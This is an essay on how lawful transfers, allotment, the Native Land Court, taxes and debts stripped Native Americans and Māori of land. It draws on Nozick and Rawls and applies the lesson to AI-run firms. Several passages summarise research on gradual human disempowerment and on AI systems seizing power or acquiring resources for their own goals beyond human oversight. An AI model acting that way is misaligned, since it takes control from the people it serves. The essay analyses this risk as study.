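# How Lawful Sales, Leases and Debts Could Move Assets from People to AI-Run Firms, and Which Rules Would Stop It

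## What it means to lose assets by lawful, agreed steps

Dispossession is a group's loss of most of its assets, or of control over them. Groups have been dispossessed by conquest and confiscation, but also through sales, leases, mortgages, tax forfeitures and court-ordered auctions that the courts of the day upheld. Native American tribes lost about two thirds of their land in the half-century after 1887, when the United States began dividing reservations into individually owned parcels. Māori in New Zealand and Black farmers in the American South also lost most of their land, much of it in similar legal ways. Artificial intelligence now raises the same kind of problem, because companies have begun to let software act for them. Firms run by such software might come to own most of what people now own, or control how it is used, without anyone breaking the law.

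Such a process is hard to judge because courts mostly look at one deed at a time. A judge asks whether the seller owned the land, signed the paper and understood it, and whether the buyer lied. If a thousand deeds each pass, all the sales are valid, and the group that made them may have nothing left to sell. Knowing that each sale was valid is not enough to determine whether something went wrong, or who did it.

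### Title, benefit and control

Owning something combines several rights and powers that different parties can hold separately. Suppose a company owns a farm worth $1 million, a bank has lent the company $700,000 at 6% interest, and a hired manager runs the farm. The farm earns $60,000 a year after running costs.

Title is legally recognised ownership, and the company has it. Benefit is the right to an asset's income or value. Here the bank has most of it, because it receives $42,000 a year in interest, while the company's shareholders are left with $18,000. Control is the practical power to decide how to use the asset. The manager has control day to day, and chooses the crops, hires the workers and decides when to sell the harvest.

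Title, control and benefit can each move without the others. If the shareholders sell their shares, the benefit passes to the buyers, but the company keeps title. If the company leases the land to a neighbour for thirty years, control passes to the neighbour, again with no change of title. If the company stops paying the bank, the bank can force a sale, which transfers title as well. A measure of dispossession that counts only changes of title will miss the share sale and the lease.

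In *Distributive Justice*, abridged from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) describes the core of a property right as the right to determine what happens to a thing. This is close to control as defined here, except that control is a fact rather than a right. A manager whose employers never overrule a decision has control, whatever the terms of the contract.

### Chosen, pressured and imposed transfers

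Consent comes in degrees, and one test sorts most cases: what would have happened if the owner had said no?

In a chosen transfer, an owner who refuses gives up only the price offered. For example, a seventy-year-old farmer whose children have moved away might sell her farm at the market price and retire, but she would still have a working farm if she refused.

In a transfer under pressure, the owner can refuse, but selling is the least bad option, for example when a debt falls due, a tax bill arrives or the household runs out of food. An imposed transfer happens whether or not the owner agrees. For example, the state may take land for unpaid tax and auction it, or a court may order the sale of a jointly owned farm because one co-owner asked for it.

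A single loss can involve all of these. Suppose a legislature makes land taxable against its owners' wishes, and an owner falls behind on the tax and sells land to pay it. The register then shows only a deed with a willing seller and a price. A historian who works from deeds alone will therefore count too many sales as freely chosen. The opposite mistake is to treat every sale by a poor owner as compelled, which denies that poor owners ever made decisions about their own land.

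### Nozick: just steps from a just start

Nozick argues that a chain of valid transfers from a just starting point cannot produce an unjust result merely by being long. His theory has principles for acquiring things nobody owns, for transferring them, and for rectifying breaches of the first two principles. It follows that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just". Nozick compares this to logic, where any number of valid inferences from true premises will never lead to a false conclusion.

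Nozick's Wilt Chamberlain example starts from whatever distribution of wealth the reader thinks fair. Chamberlain, a basketball star, signs a contract that gives him twenty-five cents from every home ticket. Over the season a million people come, each dropping the money into a box with his name on it, and he ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to give him some of it, and people who never went to a game still have exactly what they had. Nozick argues that no one therefore has grounds to complain. He concludes that free exchange will upset any favoured pattern of holdings, and that anyone who wants to preserve the pattern must continually stop people from trading or take things back.

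The same argument applies when people transfer farms to a land company instead of quarters to Chamberlain. But it does not excuse most historical dispossession, because Nozick rules out theft, fraud, enslavement and forcibly excluding people from competing in exchanges. He also insists that a claim depends on what actually happened. A thief's victims could have given him their goods, but they didn't, so he has no claim to them. A deed that only looks like a free sale fails for the same reason. Nozick lists the questions about what later generations owe when a holding rests on an old wrong, but says he knows of no thorough treatment of them.

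His account of force also divides the cases in the middle of the scale. In his view, other people force someone when they threaten aggression to limit that person's options, and he describes taxes on earnings this way. He distinguishes such cases from "other cases of limited choices which are not forcings". If this reasoning extends to land taxes, as seems fair, a family that sells to pay them is forced to sell. A family that sells because the harvest failed is not forced, and neither is a debtor who borrowed freely.

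Nozick does look at the total in one part of his theory, the "Lockean proviso" (after John Locke), under which taking unowned things into ownership must not leave other people worse off. If the proviso bars someone from appropriating all the drinkable water in the world, Nozick writes, it also bars that person from buying it all. The blog Natural Rights Libertarian concludes from this that a person may not take some of the water in a desert and then buy the rest in a series of purchases. Earlier purchases can therefore make the last one wrong, even if it is as honest as the first.

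How much this limit matters depends on what "worse off" is measured against. Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) quotes and attacks Nozick's stated belief that a free market would not in fact breach the proviso. The post supposes that Nozick must be comparing the market with a state of nature with no property at all. Nearly any modern economy leaves people better off than that, so the proviso would almost never apply. Natural Rights Libertarian reads the baseline as other forms of ownership that might have developed instead, which is much more demanding. A tribe that lost its land to private buyers may be better off than people with no property system but worse off than if it had kept the land in common.

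### Rawls: fair agreements that wear away their own conditions

Nozick's Harvard colleague John Rawls answered him in *The Basic Structure as Subject* (Rawls 1978), an essay first published in 1977. Rawls holds that justice applies first to the "basic structure", meaning the way a society's main institutions fit together, assign rights and duties, and divide the gains from cooperation. This structure includes the legally recognised forms of property. Rawls therefore asks whether the rules of property and exchange are themselves just, while Nozick takes them as the fixed test of each step.

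Rawls argues that even if the starting point was just and each agreement was fair when made, many separate agreements can over time concentrate wealth until the conditions that make agreements fair no longer hold. Those conditions include roughly comparable bargaining positions, real alternatives and an equal say in politics. No party to any one agreement can foresee or prevent this, so no rule addressed to the parties can fix it. Rawls therefore wants two sets of rules. Ordinary contract law governs individual dealings, while inheritance law, taxation and education keep the background fair, and people may then trade as they like. This somewhat weakens Nozick's complaint about constant interference, since people can plan around a published inheritance tax as they plan around any other tax. Rawls later compared such rules to a sports league giving its weakest teams the first pick of new players,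 which keeps the matches worth playing without cancelling any results.

Nozick and Rawls would disagree about a valley where one company buys ninety of a hundred family farms over thirty years, each at a price that pleases the seller. The company trucks its crops to its own plant, so the local packing house closes, and later the school. The last ten families then sell because a farm with no packing house in reach cannot cover its costs. The first families sold freely, but their sales put the last ten under pressure to sell. Nozick would find no wrong here unless the proviso applied, since the company had a right to buy the farms and the packing house had a right to close. Rawls would not have to blame the company either, but he would fault the property, tax and inheritance rules that let the valley's owners lose their economic position. He would change those rules without reversing the sales.

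The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to Nozick that someone who pays to see Chamberlain play has not thereby agreed that Chamberlain should be rich, or that he should have the power over others that comes with riches (Philosophy, et cetera, 2005). Each fan might prefer an equal society and still see no sense in boycotting the game alone. Nozick had already noticed this coordination problem and used it for the opposite purpose. Because far-flung people cannot coordinate their choices to preserve a pattern of distribution, he thought it unrealistic to expect the pattern to last without compulsion. Both observations are correct. Cohen's implies that a seller's consent covers the sale itself and tells us little about whether the seller wanted the combined result of many such sales.

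A libertarian reply to Rawls, *The Later Rawls's Critique of Libertarianism* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2012), concedes that Nozick reduces public law to "a network of private agreements" and that this is a real defect. But it argues that competing courts and associations could produce common rules binding everyone, without a state to impose them. Background rules would still be needed, though someone other than the state would supply them. This concession and the proviso make the dispute narrower than it first looks. Nozick's own theory sometimes judges transactions together, and he and Rawls differ over how bad the combined effect must get before anyone may object to it.

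### Why institutions have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of the worry that AI could cause such a cumulative loss. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace humans in many small steps, with no sudden seizure of power and no coordination among the machines.

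Kulveit and colleagues begin the economic part of their argument with two figures for the United States. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and pay for labour had stayed at around 60% for over a century when they wrote. (The first measures spending and the second income, so they are not parts of one total.) These figures describe an economy in which people mostly produce things for other people. A shopper can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages and the shopper has money to spend, mainly from their own work. The economy serves coffee drinkers without anyone having designed it to, because businesses need their labour and custom. People also steer the economy on purpose, through strikes and boycotts, but Kulveit and colleagues think the unplanned dependence matters more.

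If AI does the work, most income no longer goes to workers, households have less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what households want. Competition encourages this shift, because a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than now, but their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Under the no-property reading of Nozick's proviso, only absolute disempowerment would count as a wrong. Rawls would also object to relative disempowerment if it deprived people of their fair say in politics.

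This forecast is inferred from a mechanism and depends heavily on the premise that AI will replace nearly all human work. Labour's share of income held steady through a century of mechanisation, which is some evidence against that premise. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move into harder ones, whereas AI competes across almost all thinking work. They also accept that people might live from capital, redistribution or a basic income instead of wages. That possibility makes owning assets more important, because a household that sells its land or shares to get through a few bad years gives up the income that was supposed to replace its wage.

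### Two ways of losing assets to AI

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps and can negotiate, buy or sign without a human approving each step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes a loop in which agents that run on large language models plan how to make progress, act through the tools available to them, observe the outcome and repeat. The surrounding software can include checkpoints where a person must approve an action, and an agent with fewer checkpoints has more autonomy. An agent told to assemble 5,000 hectares of orchard within a budget might search land registers, send offers, note which owners refuse and revise its prices.

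The firm that gives such an instruction is the agent's principal, the person or company that the agent acts for and that is bound by what the agent does. A company is an AI-run firm if agents make most of its decisions about buying, pricing and contracts, whoever owns its shares. People usually own the shares, and the orchard would belong to the company, not the software.

"Losing assets to AI" can therefore mean that wealth moves to a few human shareholders, who use the agents as very good buyers, set the goals, collect the profits and can switch the agents off. It can also mean that control moves to the agents. That could happen even if the hundred families from the valley held all the company's shares and drew good dividends but no longer decided anything, as is already common among shareholders of large companies. Kulveit and colleagues raise both possibilities, and doubt that people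 could closely oversee AI labour that is too fast, large and complex to follow.

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of loss. "Incapacitation" is the loss of people's capacity to build a decent life, including food, shelter and social ties. "Disenfranchisement" is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A handful of shareholders who owned nearly everything could incapacitate everyone else, but humanity would not be disenfranchised, because Bales counts even the whims of a single human dictator as human influence. If AI agents managed everything for well-paid shareholders who had stopped making decisions, humanity would be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Either arrangement might also involve what Bales calls "domination", which is illegitimate power over others.

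Bales's main concern is AI systems that seize power for goals of their own. Part of that argument is that many goal-driven systems might try to acquire money because it helps with almost any goal, though Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Lawful accumulation does not depend on AI wanting money, because an agent can buy land on its principal's instructions without wanting land itself. The remedies also differ. A tax on large holdings would reduce the shareholders' wealth but would not put a person back in charge of a company that its agents run.

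## How shared land became individual titles that could be sold

A private buyer can acquire land only from someone with the power to sell it. In the mid-nineteenth century, most families on Native American reservations and in Māori districts used particular fields, fishing places and grazing land as members of a larger group. No single member could sell the land, mortgage it or lose it to a creditor. New Zealand changed this by statute in 1865, and the United States did so in 1887. The statutes made the later private sales possible by replacing group holdings with individual titles, which owners could sell or mortgage and creditors or tax collectors could seize.

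### The Dawes Act and "surplus" land

Allotment is the division of tribal land into parcels held by individuals, and each parcel is also called an allotment. US officials had made 7,673 allotments by 1886 under treaties, special laws and informal arrangements, according to *What Were the Results of Allotment?*, an essay by the historian E. A. Schwartz for the Native American Documents Project. The General Allotment Act of 1887, usually called the Dawes Act, let the president order the division of most reservations whether or not the tribe agreed.

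The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* describes how allotment worked. Heads of families chose parcels for themselves and their children, usually of 40 to 160 acres. If someone had not chosen within four years, a government agent could choose for them, so refusing to choose did not keep the tribe's land together. For the next 25 years the United States held legal title to each parcel in trust, while the allottee had the use of it. During that time the state could not tax the land, and any contract to sell it was void. After that, the government was to issue a fee patent, the document that turned the allotment into property that could be taxed and sold.

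The Act treated the land left after allotment as surplus. The secretary of the interior could negotiate to buy it from the tribe, with Congress's approval, and the government then sold it to settlers in tracts of up to 160 acres. The government held the tribe's payment in trust, and Congress could spend it on the tribe's "education and civilization".

The size of the surplus depended on how many members the tribe had. Suppose a reservation had 500,000 acres and 1,500 members, and each member received 160 acres. Allotment would use 240,000 acres and leave 260,000 for settlers. This calculation would include no land for members not yet born or for the tribe's shared hunting and grazing.

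### Where 90 million acres went

Native landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. According to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation, 60 million acres of the loss were surplus land and 27 million were individual allotments. The Native Lands Advocacy Project's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations* cites a 1935 study that divides the surplus into land that tribes ceded outright and land that stayed inside reservation boundaries but was open to homesteaders.

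| Route | Acres lost | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus land ceded by tribes | 38 million | 42% |
| Surplus land opened to homesteaders | 22 million | 24% |
| Individual allotments | 27 million | 30% |
| Remainder these figures do not explain | 3 million | 3% |

Even if the unexplained 3 million acres all came from individual allotments, transfers by individuals would make up only a third of the loss. Whole tribes lost the other two thirds in dealings with the government. Some of those dealings took the form of negotiated purchases, but the tribe was negotiating with the same government that had decided to divide the reservation and would keep the proceeds. Most of this land therefore belongs nearer the imposed end of the scale than the chosen end, although the pressure must have varied from tribe to tribe.

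Collective title also protected land less than the contrast with allotment suggests. Schwartz compared official statistics and found that 47 reservations and agencies still unallotted in 1904 had lost more than 37% of their land since 1887. Holding land in common kept private buyers from approaching one member at a time, but it did not stop the government from taking or buying land from the whole group.

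### Who counted as competent

The 25-year trust was supposed to give new owners time to learn to manage property, but Congress soon let officials cut it short. In 1905 the Supreme Court ruled that Native people became citizens, subject to state law, as soon as they received allotments. The Burke Act of 1906 postponed citizenship until they received the fee patent. It also allowed the secretary of the interior to issue that patent early to any allottee "competent and capable of managing his or her affairs". Issuing the patent ended all restrictions on sale, mortgage and taxation.

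McMillen (2025), in *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*, traces how officials used this power. While Congress was debating the bill, the assistant commissioner of Indian affairs called it "hardly conceivable" that a secretary would issue a patent against the owner's will. At first owners did have to apply. The Indian Office, the federal agency that supervised reservations, approved nearly every application in 1907 and 1908. In 1908 it found that 60% of the people with fee patents had already lost their land. Some of them had presumably applied because they wanted to sell, so the figure is a poor guide to what would happen to owners who never asked for one.

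In 1909 the Indian Office sent its first competency commission to the Omaha reservation in Nebraska. The commission decided which allottees could manage without federal supervision. Its members sympathised with local white people who wanted land. They issued patents (titles that could be sold) to people who had not applied, people who objected and people who could not speak, read or write English. According to McMillen, the Omaha lost 95% of their land.

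The Indian Office became more cautious for a few years, until Franklin Lane became secretary of the interior and Cato Sells became commissioner of Indian affairs. In 1913 Lane told Sells that he wanted to release competent owners from supervision whether or not they petitioned for it. Sells's deputy, Edgar Meritt, warned that forcing patents on people raised "a serious question of law", because the Supreme Court had held a year earlier that an allottee's freedom from tax was a property right. Sells went ahead, and commissions visited sixteen reservations within a year. But local superintendents issued far more patents, 13,545 between 1906 and the end of 1917, compared with 1,824 from the commissions.

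Some officials drew odd conclusions about competence. In 1912 the agent at Crow Creek, in South Dakota, wrote that asking for a fee patent was evidence of incompetence, since an owner could use trust land in all the same ways without paying tax on it. A few years later the superintendent at Coeur d'Alene, in Idaho, treated an owner's refusal of a patent as a sign of competence, which by his reasoning meant that the people who best understood a patent's drawbacks should get one.

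In April 1917, Sells's Declaration of Policy largely replaced individual assessments of competence with a test of ancestry. Able-bodied adults of less than half Native descent were to receive full control of their property, and a 1919 change added those of exactly half. Others still had to be found competent. In 1918, Sells acknowledged that land patents were going to people who had asked not to receive them.

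McMillen counts more than 32,000 fee patents, covering 4.2 million acres, between 1906 and 1920. More than half were issued in 1917 or later, and the Indian Office forced about 10,000 of the total on owners without their consent. Owners apparently wanted, or at least applied for, the other 22,000 or so, though some of the applications were fraudulent. At the Otoe agency in Oklahoma, for example, the superintendent and a clerk colluded with a land dealer to fill in applications for two dozen people and vouch for their competence.

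All 32,000 patents together covered less than a sixth of the 27 million acres lost from individual allotments. If the forced patents covered parcels of average size, about 131 acres, they put some 1.3 million acres on the market. The Native Lands Advocacy Project also reports sales of about 2.4 million acres of inherited land between 1903 and 1934, and 1.3 million acres of other allotted land between 1908 and 1934. Even if these categories do not overlap and every patented acre was lost, the total is only about 8 million acres. Much of the rest probably left through allotments whose trust period had run out and through special laws for particular tribes. In 1906, for instance, Congress lifted the restrictions on sale for all adults of mixed descent on the White Earth reservation in Minnesota.

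### Consent after the fact

Many owners foresaw that they would lose their land. In 1914 James Fast Horse, at Pine Ridge in South Dakota, said that land under fee patent "would melt like snow". Owners could not pay the new taxes, so they sold the land, or mortgaged it and then defaulted. Refusing a patent made little difference. When Peter Dillon, also at Pine Ridge, objected to his patent in 1918, the superintendent told him that the tax collector already knew of it and that he would lose the land if the tax went unpaid, whether or not he took the patent.

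Three Coeur d'Alene owners, Morris Antelope, Anasta Smo and Philip Wildshoe, refused the fee patents and the tax. Under their trust patents, the land was to be free of tax for 25 years, and Antelope argued that officials could not shorten that period without the owners' agreement. The superintendent answered that a council of all the Indians in the United States, meeting for a year, could not change the law. But in December 1920 the Interior Department's solicitor agreed with Antelope, and the department cancelled the fee patents the next month. The counties still wanted the tax for 1918 to 1920, so the United States sued on behalf of Antelope and Smo.

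A federal trial judge sided with the counties, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *United States v. Benewah County* (1923). It held that the allottees' 25-year freedom from local tax was a vested property right, which the government could remove only by due process of law. The court therefore read the Burke Act as allowing early patents only if an owner applied or consented. Antelope and Smo had refused, so fee title had never passed to them and the counties could not tax the land.

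The judges treated the bar on selling differently from the tax exemption. Following earlier Supreme Court cases, the Ninth Circuit said that Congress could lift the bar with or without the owner's consent, because it was a limit Congress had placed on the owner, while freedom from tax was a right the owner held. For someone trying to keep land in a family or tribe, this distinction is almost backwards, because the bar protected owners from creditors, dishonest buyers and their own bad years, yet the courts gave them no right to keep it.

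*Benewah* could have helped thousands of people, but the Indian Office interpreted it narrowly. Charles Burke, who had sponsored the 1906 Act in Congress and was now commissioner, said the decision matched what he had always intended. He then adopted a rule that excluded most of the owners the decision might have covered. He wrote that accepting a patent later had the same effect as applying for it, so an owner who had accepted one had waived the objection. Mortgaging or selling any part of the land counted as acceptance, even if the owner had never physically received the patent.

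Burke's rule denied help to the owners who had lost the most. Under it, people who had mortgaged land to pay an illegal tax counted as having consented to the patent that led to the tax. Owners who had not objected also counted as consenting, including some who had no chance to object. The Indian Office had issued patents to soldiers away at war and to pupils in boarding schools, and one Potawatomi man learned of his only in 1926, after the county had sold his land for unpaid tax. At Pine Ridge, Hattie Clifford did not want a patent but signed a receipt for one because her neighbours believed that people who refused would lose their land.

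Congress wrote much of Burke's rule into law in 1927. The statute, quoted in *United States v. Ferry County* (1938), let the secretary cancel a patent issued without the owner's application or consent, provided the owner had not mortgaged or sold any of the land. A 1931 law also allowed cancellation for the land an owner still held after selling part of it. McMillen puts the number of cancellations under both laws at about 470, less than 5% of the forced patents.

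Government lawyers later came to view consent differently. In 1934 an assistant attorney general wrote that paying a tax under threat of losing the land was compulsion. Later in the decade, another Justice Department lawyer argued that real consent required consciously giving up a known right. Courts began to treat consent as a fact to establish in each case. In *United States v. Lewis County, Idaho* (1938), the Ninth Circuit sent a dispute back for a finding on whether the owner had agreed to the patent. If the owner had not agreed, the county would lose its claim for unpaid tax. It would also have to refund what it had collected, without interest, though a refund was of little use to people who had already lost their land.

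Descendants tried again in the 1980s. Clara Hudson, a Rosebud Sioux woman, received a fee patent in December 1917 without applying for one, and signed a receipt for it. A year later she mortgaged the land for $2,500, and in July 1919 she sold it for $12,500 to a buyer who took over the mortgage. Her family sued to recover it in one of thirteen similar cases in the US District Court for the District of South Dakota. In *Bordeaux v. Hunt* (1985), the judge called the removal of the land from trust "regrettable" but legal. He read *Benewah* as a case about tax only, and found that the Burke Act did not require owners to apply for a patent.

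The Minnesota Supreme Court had reasoned otherwise in 1977. It held that the tax exemption came from the trust, so if the exemption survived, the trust must have survived too. The South Dakota judge called this "clearly wrong". He also cited a 1915 case in which judges had found an owner incompetent and the patent improper, yet left the land with a later good-faith buyer. The rule is fair to that buyer, but it means that proving the original wrong may not bring back land that has been resold. Neither Hudson's deed nor the price she received shows whether she would have sold if her land had stayed in trust.

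### The Native Land Court

The Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori leaders and the British Crown signed in 1840, guaranteed Māori undisturbed possession of their lands until they wished to sell. Māori customary rights did not fit the kind of sale settlers wanted. Drawing on the historian Stuart Banner, Nichols (2020) explains in *Theft Is Property!* that Māori held rights to particular uses of land. One family might fish in a stream, and another might gather fruit from a tree beside it at a certain time of year. Several families could hold rights over the same ground, and no one person could transfer them all. By the late 1850s, North Island tribes were also acting together in refusing to sell.

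The government created titles that settlers could buy. Under New Zealand's *Native Lands Act 1862*, the ordinary courts could not recognise customary rights until the owners had a certificate of title. *The Native Lands Act, 1865* set up a permanent Native Land Court to issue these certificates. According to the Act's section headings, a Māori claimant applied, the court gave notice and heard the claim, and surveyors marked out the land. The court could then issue a certificate and recommend limits on sale. The certificate led to a Crown grant, which gave ordinary freehold title. Any sale of land without a certificate was void.

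Māori who wanted secure legal recognition so they could keep their land therefore had to use the same procedure as those who wanted to sell. The procedure was also expensive. Te Ara's *Problems with the Land Court*, an entry by Richard Boast in the official encyclopedia of New Zealand, reports that the survey alone could easily cost 20–25% of a block's value. The court ordered titles for about 1.2 million acres in its first twenty months.

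The 1865 Act also limited each certificate to ten owners. A tribe could hold title in its own name only if the block was larger than 5,000 acres. Boast suggests in Te Ara's *The Native Land Court in practice* that the ten may have been meant as trustees for everyone else with rights in the land. But they became its legal owners once they received Crown grants.

Suppose 300 people had rights in a block of 4,000 acres. After the hearing, ten of them could sell all of it. The other 290 had no title and could not stop a sale, because the buyer did not need their consent. Even if the ten were honest and the buyer paid a fair price, a sale that the signers chose could still be imposed on nearly everyone else.

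The rule also put pressure on the people who signed. Traders in Hawke's Bay, on the east coast of the North Island, gave chiefs generous credit for building materials, brandy and suits, and an official reported in 1867 that the chiefs had begun selling land "in every direction" to pay. After Māori and some settlers protested, a commission with two Māori and two European members investigated in 1873 under a Supreme Court judge. In his main report, the judge rejected claims that settlers had committed fraud but strongly criticised the Native Land Court for the way it created titles.

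Parliament abolished the ten-owner rule the same year and had the court record every owner of a block. The chief judge, Francis Fenton, complained that the new Act was meant "to do celestial justice". The change protected people whom the old rule had left out, but lists of owners grew longer with each generation, which made the land harder to manage. The court could also defy ministers. When the government told it to stay out of confiscated land at Tauranga, the judges heard the cases anyway, until special legislation stopped them. Even an independent court can transfer a great deal of land if its task is to turn customary rights into titles that can be sold.

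In 1843 the naturalist Ernst Dieffenbach reported that every inch of New Zealand had an owner, though some British officials recognised Māori ownership only of land that Māori occupied or cultivated. By about 1900, according to Te Ara, the court was running out of land to investigate outside special areas such as the Urewera. *Māori Land Law in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025) puts Māori freehold land, most of which is now legally protected against sale, at about 1.3 million of the country's 26.8 million hectares, or 5%. That figure excludes ordinary freehold land that Māori own. The court was responsible for only part of the loss since 1843, which also includes confiscations and direct Crown purchases.

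### Property made in the act of taking it

Critics of Indigenous land claims often point to an apparent contradiction between claimants' arguments that settlers stole the land from its owners and that no one can own land. If the land was not property, the critics reply, it could not have been stolen. The philosopher Max Stirner raised the same difficulty in 1844 against radicals who called all property theft.

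Nichols answers that in these colonies, the same process turned land into property and took it from Indigenous people. By property he means one person's ability to exclude others from a thing, and he argues that many Indigenous societies had no such relationship covering everything within a surveyed boundary. Colonial governments created that kind of ownership and assigned it to Indigenous people under conditions in which they could do little with it except give it up. They appeared as the land's "original owners" only afterwards. Nichols calls this "recursive dispossession", because the taking creates the ownership it seems to presuppose. He quotes the Lakota writer Vine Deloria Jr. as saying that the law had left the tribes with "the right only to sell".

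The fee patent fits this description well. It let owners sell and mortgage their land but, as the agent at Crow Creek had noticed, gave them no new way to use it. It also brought a tax bill that made selling more likely. The ten-owner rule fits even better, because the court gave ten people a power over the land that custom may never have given anyone.

The argument has two problems. First, the power to sell has value, as the US Supreme Court noted in 1919 when it said that lifting a restriction gave land "the added worth of exchangeability". It helps an owner who wants to move away or exchange poor land for better. Second, most of the land lost under allotment was taken as surplus, without first becoming any individual Native owner's property. Nichols could reply that the government still turned this tribal land into homesteads as it took it, but then Native owners did not have even a right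 to sell it.

Historians of the Dawes Act mostly accept that the reformers behind it meant well. Francis Paul Prucha credits the Act to eastern humanitarians who feared that settlers would overrun the reservations and leave tribes with nothing unless each family had its own title. Frederick Hoxie argues that neither the reformers nor westerners who wanted land could have passed the law alone. The economist Leonard Carlson built two statistical models of how officials chose reservations for allotment, one based on the government's role as guardian and the other on the likely gains to settlers, speculators and merchants. The second model fitted better, but Carlson still rejected the idea that the policy was a thinly disguised plan to take the land. He thought outside interests had used a loosely defined programme for their own purposes.

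These findings are compatible with Nichols's argument, which is about how the new titles worked and does not depend on anyone having planned the outcome. Schwartz is more sceptical about one of the reformers' aims, promoting Native farming. He searched the minutes of the 1886 conference at Lake Mohonk, New York, where reformers discussed the bill, and found a single mention of this aim in 48 pages. Someone had asked Dawes whether new owners would receive seed and tools, and he did not know whether Congress would pay for them.

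The reformers also had official estimates of how much farmland each reservation contained. Schwartz found that on 13 reservations and agencies where allotments covered less land than officials had judged fit for crops, the area under cultivation almost doubled between 1887 and 1904. On 28 others, allotments covered about three times as much land as was fit for crops. There the area under cultivation fell by more than a sixth and grain production by almost half, although cattle numbers rose. Nichols describes ownership that people could use only by giving it up. That description is therefore too strong for the places with good soil, but closer to the truth where a family received 160 acres it could not farm.

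## How taxes and debts turned owners into sellers

Many owners who wanted to keep their land sold it because they had bills they could pay only in money. For Native American owners, the bill was often the county property tax, which began when a fee patent took an allotment out of trust. Māori owners owed money to surveyors, courts and storekeepers.

### Tsomah's account

In December 1928 a Kiowa woman named Tsomah put her thumbmark to a statement, quoted by McMillen, about losing her allotment. She had not wanted a fee patent but had to take one. The news frightened her because she expected to mortgage or sell the land and did not know how she would then get groceries. When the tax fell due, she said, "we didn't have the money so had to sell our land". The sale also had to cover her other debts.

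Tsomah may have hoped for compensation, which would have given her a reason to stress how little choice she had. But the 1927 law on cancelling patents offered nothing to people who had already sold, and McMillen considers her story typical. Households with little cash borrowed against the land to pay the tax, as one Blackfeet woman did with a $70 mortgage. They then owed interest as well as the next tax bill. Households that fell behind sold the land to clear the mortgage, or lost it to the lender or the county.

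An invented example shows how a small tax can lead an owner to sell. Suppose a family owns land worth $3,000 and grows much of its own food. It earns $150 a year in cash and spends $130 on things it cannot grow, which leaves $20. The county then introduces a tax of $45 a year. Each year the family borrows the missing $25 at 10% interest, with the land as security, and adds the unpaid interest to the loan.

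| Year (illustrative) | Interest added | New borrowing | Debt at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $25 | $25 |
| 2 | $2.50 | $25 | $52.50 |
| 3 | $5.25 | $25 | $82.75 |
| 4 | $8.28 | $25 | $116.03 |
| 5 | $11.60 | $25 | $152.63 |

After five years the debt is about 5% of what the land is worth, but more than the family's cash income for a year. If the lender demands repayment then, the family must sell land or find another lender, and a new loan would not close the yearly gap. At 18%, the rate Kiowa owners faced on their tax bills, the debt would be $179. But the sequence was not inevitable, because an extra $25 a year in wages or rent would have made the borrowing unnecessary.

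Tsomah did not choose the patent or the tax. If she had refused to sell, the county could have taken the land for the unpaid tax. She agreed to the sale only in the sense that she preferred it to a tax auction, which might have left her with nothing.

### How a county took land for unpaid tax

State rules differed, but usually an official first assessed the land's value, and the county then applied its tax rate to that figure. On reservations, the agent often started this process. At Pine Ridge, where the Indian Office issued 682 patents that owners had neither applied for nor agreed to, the agent reported new patents to the local tax authorities.

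If the owner did not pay the tax, the county added interest or penalties, published a notice and held an auction. In a common version, the winning bidder paid the overdue tax and received a certificate instead of the land. The owner could then cancel the sale by repaying the bidder, with interest and costs, within a redemption period that often lasted two or three years. If the owner did not do so, the bidder could obtain a tax deed, which ended the owner's title. If nobody bid, the county could take the land.

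Caleb Carter, a Nez Perce owner in Idaho, lost title to his land over unpaid taxes, without mortgaging or selling anything. According to *United States v. Nez Perce County, Idaho*, the county began taxing the land in 1922. Carter paid until 1927 and then fell behind. Around 1930 he applied to have the patent cancelled and the land returned to trust, but the county obtained a tax deed in 1932.

Property could sell for very little at tax auctions. Suppose the family in the example pays no tax for three years. With interest at 18%, it owes about $161, and the county needs to recover only that sum. A bidder who pays $161 gets the money back with interest if the family redeems the farm, or gets a $3,000 farm if it doesn't. Bidding $2,000 would tie up far more money for a title that someone might later challenge in court. Bidders therefore had little reason to offer much more than the amount owed,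 especially where few people had cash. When a bid did exceed that amount, some states did not return the surplus to the owner.

The right to redeem did little for people who had lost their land because they had no cash. In 1922 Commissioner Burke wrote that counties had sold many allotments for unpaid tax, or were about to, and that the owners would not be able to redeem their homes.

Published notices also failed to reach people who did not know their land was taxable. The Potawatomi man who discovered in 1926 that the county had sold his land had held a fee patent for almost ten years without hearing of it. At Round Valley, in northern California, the agent kept the plan to issue patents secret because he knew how much it would upset people. It is unclear how many owners lost land without knowing they owed anything.

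Private buyers acquired some forfeited allotments. In *United States v. Ferry County* (1941), the government sued to cancel a tax deed that John Daniels had received for a Colville family's land. Chief Justice Johnson described another buyer, who was paying a county in instalments for the allotment of a Blackfeet woman who had never applied for her fee patent. But neither case shows that the buyer had been waiting for the owner to fail to pay. There is much better evidence of such planning in New Zealand, where some storekeepers used their customers' debts to get land.

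### Paying for a title in New Zealand

Māori owners ran up costs before they had a title to sell. The Native Land Court investigated a block of land only after a survey, which the owners had to pay for. A surveyor could apply to the court for a lien, which is a claim on the land. The New Zealand Gazette's *Survey Liens, Native Land Court Notices* for July 1891 lists several such applications by one surveyor, P. E. Cheal, and deposits of £10 to £20 that people had to pay for a rehearing.

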